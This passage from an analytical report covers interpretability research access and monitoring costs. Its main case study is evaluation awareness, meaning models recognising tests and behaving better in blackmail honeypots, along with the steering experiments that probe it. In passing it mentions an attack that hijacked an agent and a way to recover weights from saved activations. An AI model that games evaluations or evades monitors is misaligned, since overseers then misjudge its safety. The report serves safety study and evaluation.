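Reading neurons directly takes no compute for dictionary training and avoids reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model. A model with a million neurons still has two million poles to label, and labelling each once would cost between $440 and $13,500 at the prices assumed earlier for dictionary features. Researchers can avoid most of the storage by keeping only the passages that activate each neuron most strongly.

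A dictionary still has an advantage when a concept is spread over several neurons, because it can represent their combined direction as one feature. It can also describe the residual stream, which includes the outputs of attention heads. The advantage may be small in the late layers of larger models, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most transcoder feature activations there came from features that closely matched single neurons.

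Studying neurons instead of trained features doesn't make access any easier for outsiders. Outsiders need activations from inside the MLPs, which tools limited to the residual stream, such as vLLM-Lens, don't return. To see what a neuron adds to the residual stream, they also need its output vector, which is part of the model's weights.

### The running cost of monitoring

Training is a one-time expense, but a developer that monitors a deployed model pays for every token the model processes. With activations of width d, a probe takes about 2d operations per token, compared with 2dn for scoring a dictionary of n features. For a model of Kimi K2's shape, which needs about 65 billion operations per token, the costs at one layer are:

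| Calculation for each token | Operations | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| One probe or one known feature | 14,336 | Less than a millionth |
| Dictionary of 65,536 features | 0.94 billion | 1.4% |
| Dictionary of 16 million features | 229 billion | 3.5 times |
| NLA explanation of 500 tokens | 33 trillion | 500 times |

Monitoring one known feature takes the same compute as running a probe, because the monitor needs only that feature's row of the encoder. A developer with a finished dictionary can therefore monitor a few hundred chosen features with very little compute, but would have to replace TopK with a fixed threshold, since TopK compares the scores of all the features. Monitoring neurons adds only the work of reading out their values, which the model already computes.

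NLAs take far too much compute to run on every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running them on even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and that SAEs or probes might be able to cover a whole reinforcement learning run where NLAs can't. When they checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they ran the NLA on only 50 random tokens from each transcript. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, this sampling found signs of suspicion on 26% of problems, according to Anthropic. It missed some cases in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. There, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple check of what the model had written, because the model voiced its suspicion in only a small part of each long answer.

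A developer could run probes on every token and use an NLA only on the passages the probes flag. That would keep the cost down, but the NLA would then cover only the kinds of problem for which someone had already built a probe.

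## Who can study deployed frontier models, and what small open models miss

Outsiders need permission to study a closed model's activations, and few can run the largest open-weight models. As a result, the models whose internals they know best are mostly much smaller than the ones people use.

### Who works on which models

Nobody appears to have published a count of feature-level studies by institution and model, but the published work follows a fairly clear pattern.

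Developers study their own deployed models. Anthropic has published internal analyses of Claude models from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI has done the same for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Qwen team and Google DeepMind have studied their companies' open-weight models and released the feature dictionaries.

Outside the developers, a few well-funded organisations work on the largest open-weight models. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, and AISI has studied GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion). AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to a model's weights. The team has relied largely on probes and steering vectors, which don't need a dictionary. It also uses small models when it wants quick results. Black, a team member, describes a project on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that collected most of its data during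 a two- or three-day hackathon.

Most other researchers work on models of a few billion parameters. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University covered every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is large by academic standards. The main tests of Switch SAEs and SharedSAE used models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to steer a mixture-of-experts model on 50 simulated tasks with tools such as web search and code execution. Its measures included how often the model stopped to ask the user a question. Steering directions meant for five separate traits acted mainly along one axis of agency. Small models often can't do tasks like these well enough for such an experiment to be meaningful. Sheshadri and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter model, but they used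 a dictionary that Goodfire had already trained.

### Feature-level analysis in system cards

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses analysis of the model's internals mainly to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation gaming, a safety test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

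Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this count is only a lower bound, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. The model's activations might reveal the cases it doesn't mention.

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* devotes more than 20 pages to white-box investigations. They cover changes in the model's internal representations during training and the effects of inhibiting its representations of being evaluated.

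According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model processed a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model's outputs expressed suspicion much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

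This is reasonable evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But a feature for AI safety may also represent norms the model learned from reading about AI safety. Suppressing the feature could make the model behave worse by weakening those norms, whether or not the model still suspected a test.

An outsider can send similar emails to the released model and count how often it blackmails or mentions a test. But to check whether the features grew, the outsider would need activations from several stages of training. Publishing the final weights would not be enough, because the earlier versions would remain private.

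#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic steered Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with vectors built from contrasting texts rather than with dictionary features. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the main result, which came from inhibiting a vector that contrasted testing with conversation. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model voice suspicion less often. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluation-awareness vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

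Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also examined Opus 4.6 but did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to give an assessment because a frontier model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results were unreliable. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no white-box access. If he is right, Apollo could not try to suppress the model's evaluation awareness and test it again, as Anthropic could.

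#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went back to using a feature dictionary for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the company's analysis, describes an SAE trained on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot taken during post-training. The team used gradients to find features that influenced the model's behaviour. These features had labels including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

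Training a dictionary on a post-training snapshot avoids the problems of reusing a base model's dictionary, but the feature labels are hard for outsiders to judge. A feature labelled "security bypass" may also be active on an ordinary security manual, and one for guilt on novels in which characters feel guilty. Outsiders would have to run such texts through the model and dictionary to find out. A label for an emotion also does not establish that the model has that emotion.

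### Replication and conflicts of interest

A developer that analyses its own model chooses the layer, features, test scenarios and steering strength, and decides which results to publish. It also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from releasing the model. Other companies have the same conflict when they test their own products, but outsiders can buy those products and repeat the tests, whereas they can repeat only the behavioural tests on a closed model.

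Anthropic published unflattering results about its own models, which counts in its favour. But readers can't tell how many features the team tried before choosing the ones it used, or whether other features would have produced more misbehaviour.

Short of releasing weights, developers have responded to the problem by including control experiments in their system cards, publishing methods and tools that outsiders can try on open models, and inviting outside evaluators to test models before release. Programmes that give researchers access to the internals of closed models would address the problem more directly.

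Outside testing before release is useful even without internal access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot, for signs that they would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The team also used the models' behaviour and direct prompting to measure how well they could tell a test from real use. These results on closed models are independent and don't rely on a developer's labels, but they can't confirm that a particular feature caused the behaviour.

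#### Repeating Anthropic's method on GLM-5

AISI's Model Transparency team checked the method itself by repeating it on an open-weight model. GLM-5 was large enough to show signs of evaluation gaming, and the team could read and change its activations. They built each steering vector from two contrasting texts:

v = a(deployment text) − a(test text)

Here, a is the model's activation on each text. Adding v at every layer should make the model treat a test more like real use. The team tried this steering in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone, and used mathematics and tool-use tests to check that it had not damaged the model's other abilities.

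They also tried control vectors that should have had nothing to do with blackmail, including one made from a pair of sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the work, reports that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced no blackmail and frequent remarks about being tested. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

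If a sentence about shelves can change blackmail behavior this much, a change after suppressing evaluation awareness is by itself weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Smith says the AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming.

The result is in some tension with the Opus 4.6 card, where the random controls had much smaller effects. The two models may simply differ, but the choice of control could also matter. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about:

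1 ÷ √d

At a width of 7,168 this is only 0.012, so a random vector hardly changes any particular direction the model uses. The difference between two real sentences consists of directions the model does use, so it may disturb the model far more. If Anthropic's controls were random in this geometric sense, they were too easy to beat. Running the bookshelf vector on Opus 4.6 would be a simple test of this, but only Anthropic can run it or let someone else do so.

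### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Researchers who can't study a deployed frontier model often hope to learn the same things from a smaller one, but whether this works depends on what they want to know.

Evaluation gaming is the clearest published example of what studying only small open models can miss. Read and colleagues (2026) found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. The vLLM-Lens developers gave this as one reason for building a tool that could handle very large models.

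The tests used honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave while seeming to go unobserved. One was the blackmail scenario that Anthropic had used. Researchers can sort the runs by whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, then compare the rates of misbehaviour:

gap = P(misbehaves | no suspicion voiced) − P(misbehaves | suspicion voiced)

A large positive gap suggests gaming. Kimi K2.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in roughly a quarter of its runs in the blackmail scenario, but it blackmailed about as often in those runs as in the others. So it was aware of the test without obviously gaming it. In a different scenario, involving an email about funding, it voiced suspicion in only about 7% of runs.

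This comparison can understate or overstate the effect of suspicion. A model may suspect a test in every run but mention it in only some, which would hide the gap. Runs in which the model voices suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as longer reasoning, that could explain a gap. The steering experiments on GLM-5 were a natural next step because of these problems, and their untidy results matter for the same reason.

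The comparison between models also cannot isolate the effect of size, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 differ from smaller models in training data and post-training as well as parameter count. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found large differences among very large models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and GLM 5.1 scored 39% on its measure of how often a model recognised a test and adjusted its answers. Kimi's score looks more like gaming than the earlier result for K2.5 did, although the version and the measure were different.

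#### Findings that hold across sizes

Other evidence suggests that evaluation awareness grows gradually. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risks, describes it as following a power law with model size, based on 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the measure by the same factor, so researchers could estimate a large model's awareness from several small ones. They would still have to extrapolate far beyond that range for Kimi K2.5, which has 14 times as many parameters as the largest of the 15 models.

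This is compatible with the finding by Read and colleagues. A small model's activations may distinguish tests from real use without affecting its behaviour, in which case a probe would detect something that a honeypot does not. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning by Devbunova (2026) that probes may respond to the format of the prompts. If test questions are usually multiple-choice lists, a larger model may score higher only because it represents that format more clearly.

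Some feature-level results have carried over more convincingly. For example, the Qwen team's features for Chinese text and toxicity behaved much the same in models of different sizes. Such concepts are common in the training text and easy for a small model to represent. Researchers can also use small models to find faults in a method. If an SAE loses an important direction in a 2-billion-parameter model, they have reason to doubt the method in a larger one.

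#### Training a smaller model to behave like a larger one

Researchers can also train the behaviour they want to study into a model they can run. Hua and colleagues did this for evaluation gaming in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They used Llama Nemotron 49B, according to Paper Notes.

Hua and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on documents about its supposed habits. Some described it as adding type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluation but not during deployment. After both stages of training, the model behaved differently in the two settings. A steering vector then suppressed its evaluation awareness and made it write code as if it were deployed.

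Because the researchers knew how the model behaved when it thought it was deployed, they could tell whether steering had worked. Anthropic has no such known behaviour to compare against for Claude. But a habit that researchers train in deliberately may be simpler than one that emerges by itself, and type hints have nothing to do with a model's goals or values. The experiment therefore supports the method in a favourable case. It doesn't measure how often Claude games real safety tests, and the bookshelf result shows that the same kind of steering can be less specific on a model about 15 times larger.

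Small models are good for developing methods and studying common features. But the absence of a behaviour in a small model is weak evidence that a larger model lacks it, especially if the behaviour requires the model to reason about its own situation. For example, a researcher who studied only small models might have concluded that evaluation gaming was not yet a practical concern.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

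Outsiders can also study larger open-weight models, the best of which are now close to the frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general capability index. Its earlier estimate was three months. The average gap since January was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

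If the lag is that short, an outsider could study almost any important behaviour a few months after it appears in a closed model. This is a strong argument, and the work on GLM-5 illustrates it well.

The estimated lag varies with the measure, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for particular skills, and AISI has measured the lag in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

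| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, general index | 3.4 months |

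The estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by almost a factor of two. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also thinks that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, though he co-founded Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

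A lag in months is also different from the current gap in scores between an open model and the best closed one. yaroslavvb measures how much earlier any closed model reached the open model's score. On that measure GLM-5.2, with 51 points, was 3.4 months behind, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points. An outsider studying GLM-5.2 would have learned about a model comparable to one OpenAI released in the spring, while the public was already using a considerably stronger model.

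Models with similar scores can have different internals. Two models can solve the same share of programming tasks after different post-training, the stage where developers shape refusals, honesty and much else that safety researchers care about. A study of GLM-5 can show that evaluation gaming occurs in models of that class and that a method for detecting it has a particular flaw, but it can't show whether a given version of Claude games its tests.

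Access to open weights also depends on developers' decisions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. That delay was short, but a developer worried about misuse could decide never to release a model's weights, and the most capable models would be most likely to raise that worry.

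#### Paying for the work

Even when a model's weights are public, researchers need machines with enough memory to hold them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Heavily compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill ten GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 40 GPUs. GPUs usually come in machines of eight, so even the compressed version would require two machines. Renting those 16 GPUs for a month would cost about $35,000, assuming a price of $3 per GPU per hour.

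At the same price, the dictionary work for a model of Kimi K2's shape would cost roughly:

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 3 billion activations at Goodfire's speed | 476 | $1,400 |
| One layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 12,700 | $38,000 |
| All 61 layers, same size | 396,000 | $1.2 million |

The last two rows assume sparse kernels, GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations a second in training, and a first attempt that succeeds. They leave out storage, labelling, evaluation and salaries. Real projects would cost several times as much, because researchers usually train many dictionaries before they find good settings.

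A well-funded university group could therefore afford, in principle, to study a single layer of a near-frontier model. Without software like Goodfire's, however, collecting the 3 billion activations would cost about $39,000 instead of $1,400. Covering every layer would cost more than most academic grants provide, though a company or government institute could afford it. By the time anyone had trained and labelled dictionaries for every layer, the developer would probably have released another model, and the dictionaries would not fit it.

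## Structured access for outside researchers

An outside team with enough money to train a dictionary for a closed model would still need the developer's permission to run computations on the weights. Structured access means that the developer or another host keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through an interface or an agreed procedure.

### How the idea reached interpretability

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed such arrangements mainly to prevent misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives people both a tool and the information they need to modify it, and can't take either back. Withholding part of the software doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive answers from their chatbot DialoGPT, released the model without the code that produces its text. Users who found replacement code online could use the model without limits,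 while the rest couldn't use it at all. Shevlane instead proposed keeping a model in the cloud, where the developer can control who uses it, for what purpose, and whether they can alter it.

Shevlane mentioned interpretability only as an example, suggesting that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model at arm's length, because some information about a model has high social value but is of little use for copying it. Later work focused on this kind of research access. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager called for interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do, and in 2024, Casper and colleagues described de facto white-box access.

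Outsiders could work under four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who runs the code | What leaves the host's machines | Who pays for compute | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | The host's server, automatically | Values the researcher asks to save | Usually the host | Read and change activations, compute gradients, and perhaps train a dictionary |
| Feature interface | The host's server, using the host's dictionary | Feature numbers and strengths | The host, or users per request | Look up features and steer the ones on offer |
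| Submitted analysis | The developer's staff | Results that the developer has checked | Open to negotiation | Any step, but slowly |
| Work on the premises | The researchers, on the developer's hardware | A report, after the developer's review | Often the developer | Any step that the agreement includes |

### Remote execution

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that runs open-weight models for scientists who lack the hardware. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free Python library. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe what happens to an experiment:

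1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names a place in the model and the change to make there.
2. NNsight records the code as a graph of operations instead of running it. It can check the graph with placeholder data that has the right dimensions but no content, which catches many mistakes before they use any GPU time.
3. The library sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to a machine that already has the model in memory.
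4. That machine runs the model on the researcher's prompt and carries out each recorded operation when the computation reaches the right place.
5. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving and discards the rest.

In one example, researchers set three neurons in Llama 3 8B to a high value while the model read "The truth is the", and it continued with "lie". A researcher can run the same experiment on NDIF's machines by adding one setting to the code. This lets people debug an experiment with a small model on their own computer, then run it on a large model through NDIF.

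NNsight supports most of the steps in feature-level work. A researcher can overwrite an activation with its reconstruction, add a feature's direction, or compute gradients. NNsight also has sessions, which keep intermediate values on the server between runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say researchers can use sessions to train probes and fine-tune models remotely. Sessions could in principle also be used to train a dictionary, but a large one would need far more machine time and disk space than a shared service could easily give one user.

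NDIF hosts a fixed set of models whose weights are already public. It solves the budget problem for those models but doesn't give researchers permission to study closed ones. The software would work on a closed model, though, because NNsight users don't need to hold the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also describe the software's components as suitable for commercial deployment.

A commercial host would have to restrict what users can save. Suppose a user saves both the input *a* and the output *y* of a single weight matrix W, where y = Wa, for many tokens. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix A and the outputs as the columns of Y:

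W = Y A⁻¹

The user needs only as many independent inputs as *a* has numbers, so a few thousand or tens of thousands of tokens would be enough to recover the matrix, apart from rounding errors. Saving the residual stream at one layer does not expose any matrix this directly. A developer could therefore let users save activations there but not at most other points in the model, which would permit SAEs but not transcoders.

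#### The European pilot

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, tested whether a European university could run the same kind of service. They installed NDIF's software on a server with eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences and gave 16 researchers from seven countries free access for about six weeks. The server offered GPT-2 small and two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The largest model took up five of the eight GPUs. Participants mostly used the two smaller ones.

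The service stayed largely stable as traffic grew to more than 700 requests a day, although models sometimes froze. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, but few participants responded. For dictionary work, the more relevant feedback was users' complaints that downloading activations took up to 30 minutes and that the service had no built-in way to train a dictionary on the server.

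Downloading 43 TB of activations, the amount from Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, would take four days at a steady gigabit per second, or 40 days at a tenth of that speed, which is more typical of a shared connection. Training where the model is hosted avoids the transfer, so a service for feature-level research needs storage and training time on the server more than it needs a faster connection.

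Europe's public supercomputers cannot easily host models for outside researchers. Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on a university computing cluster and found that such machines allocate time in limited blocks, while a hosted model has to stay running for users to reach it. But a batch job that collects activations and trains a dictionary would fit those blocks well.

### An interface that returns features

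A developer can share less by running its own dictionary and returning only the features active on each token. Neuronpedia does this for open models. If 100 features are active on each token, and each feature's index and strength take six bytes, a response takes 600 bytes per token, compared with 14,336 bytes for a raw activation of Kimi K2's width.

Users of such an interface can't normally see how much of the activation the dictionary missed. The developer could fix part of this by returning one extra number for each token:

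missing share = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ ‖x‖²

Users who saw a high value would know that the listed features leave out much of what the model represented, as happened when a prompt disguised its request with scrambled spelling. They could learn almost nothing about the weights from the number. They would still have to trust that the developer had calculated it correctly.

Steering controls could also offer more than a list of features. A user could send two texts and a strength, and the server could subtract one text's activation from the other's, scale the difference by the strength, and add it while the model generates its next answer. The activations would stay on the server. This control alone would let outside researchers try the bookshelf vector from the GLM-5 experiments on Claude.

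### Submitting an analysis

Casper and colleagues discuss one such arrangement, the mock-model proposal. The developer discloses very little because it runs the finished code itself and checks the results before returning them.

Waiting for the developer is a serious problem for interpretability research, because labelling and testing a feature usually takes several rounds. If the developer takes a week over each round, ten rounds take ten weeks. This arrangement is much better suited to a fixed measurement, such as replacing activations with reconstructions and recording the loss, than to exploration.

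Researchers also need to know that the developer ran the researchers' code on the right model. Charnock and colleagues discuss two tools that could help. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run code on data from two parties without showing either party the other's data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a result came from a stated calculation without revealing the calculation's private inputs. Both probably have to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on frontier models, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

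### What developers have granted on closed models

#### Access before September 2026

Outside evaluators had little special access for several years. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, in the first half of 2023 the nonprofit METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, but it seemed to have had no special access after that. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, according to its response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey.

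Government institutes have worked with developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack took over the agent in about half of attempts. This work tested the product from the outside and did not involve the model's activations.

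METR (2026) gives the most detailed recent list of the access an outside evaluator received. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. This was much more than customers receive, but Charnock and colleagues classify raw chains of thought, checkpoints and versions without harmlessness training as black-box access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post.

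Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators now need white-box access to counter evaluation awareness. It cited Anthropic's steering of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what such access allows.

#### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" use the company's devices and offices but work for another organisation.

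Anthropic's first detailed agreement followed in October. Six METR employees received company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

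The two press accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts information about model architecture. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, says it stays off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, summarising TechCrunch, says Anthropic may remove it from a published report. Anyone who trains a dictionary learns the model's width, which is part of the architecture. METR's staff therefore can't train one if the architecture is off limits to them, but they can if it only has to stay out of their reports, provided that Anthropic also gives them activations (which neither account mentions) and compute.

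METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, a task that doesn't require access to activations.

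#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The resources on offer, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The descriptions of individual projects mostly refer to sending prompts to a checkpoint, although the term could mean a file of weights.

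Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each project. Combined with the assessors' own announcements and press reports, the terms are:

| Organisation | Subject | Main access | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Queries to checkpoints, code, data, training records | Not listed |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests | Not listed |
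| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, raw chains of thought, transcripts | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Yes, extent undefined |

Transluce has published the fullest terms for such access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises from early December. OpenAI pays for compute and supplies the devices, and Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce's staff may use some of their own tools on the models and may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so if it asked for activations, the public would learn whether OpenAI agreed.

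The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a minor limit for work on deployed models, but it would matter more to researchers comparing features across training, since most intermediate checkpoints are never released.

Apollo Research has a longer project, which embeds six researchers at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not because it might be unfavourable. OpenAI could easily cite technical infeasibility to withhold activations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

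Goodfire is the exception, because its staff will study model internals with the company's own interpretability software. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says that the access includes internal signals from training, which almost certainly means activations. This is the clearest case so far of outsiders reading the internals of a closed frontier model. It is less clear whether Goodfire may train dictionaries. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that nobody has defined the "deep access" that Goodfire says it will have.

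Goodfire is also poorly placed to act as an independent check. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Zvi thinks the project looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company and that Anthropic is one of its backers. This doesn't make Goodfire's results wrong, but readers would still want another team to repeat them.

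Critics have mainly objected that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For interpretability, permission to run code on the weights matters more than conversations with staff. The published terms don't clearly give that permission to anyone, except perhaps Goodfire.

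### Legal rights of access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording is broad enough to include activations, but it doesn't list them. A university group could use this power only if the Commission appointed its members as experts.

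The EU's code of practice for these models requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations includes at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. The code defines "appropriate" as best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process, but doesn't specify what each requires. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. On their reading, a developer could satisfy the code with black-box access alone, and letting evaluators read activations would count as the state of the art.

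American rules are weaker on this point. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments but gives those evaluators no right to a model's internals. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside auditors. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders see.

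### A request for a dictionary

Suppose an outside team asks a developer for permission to train a dictionary on a deployed model. The dimensions of closed models are mostly secret, so the example uses Kimi K2's. The team wants 131,000 features at one layer, trained on 3 billion tokens, and plans ten training runs to find good settings:

Collecting activations: 476 GPU-hours

Ten training runs at about 24 GPU-hours each: 240 GPU-hours

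Testing and steering (an assumed allowance): 300 GPU-hours

Total: about 1,000 GPU-hours

At $3 per GPU-hour this costs $3,000, and two machines with eight GPUs each could finish it in under three days. The estimate assumes that the developer already has software as fast as Goodfire's, which is plausible for a company that serves the model to millions of people. A dictionary of 16 million features would add about $38,000. Either amount is small for a frontier developer, so refusing because of compute costs would be harder to justify than refusing because of the staff time required.

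The other terms are harder to obtain. The table sets them beside the closest arrangement that a developer has agreed to:

| Term | What the team needs | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | Permission to read and overwrite activations at one layer and compute gradients | Goodfire at OpenAI, extent undefined |
| Model version | A frozen copy of a released model and, ideally, its base model | Apollo at OpenAI: selected models and checkpoints |
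| Compute | About 1,000 GPU-hours and 43 TB of temporary storage | Transluce at OpenAI: OpenAI pays for compute |
| Time | About three months | Apollo at OpenAI: four months |
| Publication | Narrow redactions and no veto | METR at Anthropic |

Each term except the first has a reasonably close precedent, though the precedents come from different agreements. Three months is an estimate. The machines would run for only a few days, and the rest of the time would go to adapting software, checking labels and designing controls. Transluce's six weeks would be tight, and the EU code's 20 business days would probably be enough to finish a dictionary but leave little time for testing.

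The team would also have to agree on which text to use to train the dictionary. A dictionary for a deployed model should cover conversations, but Anthropic does not give even METR access to customer data. The team could write its own prompts and have the model answer them. Those conversations would cover ordinary requests reasonably well but miss some of the strange things real users type.

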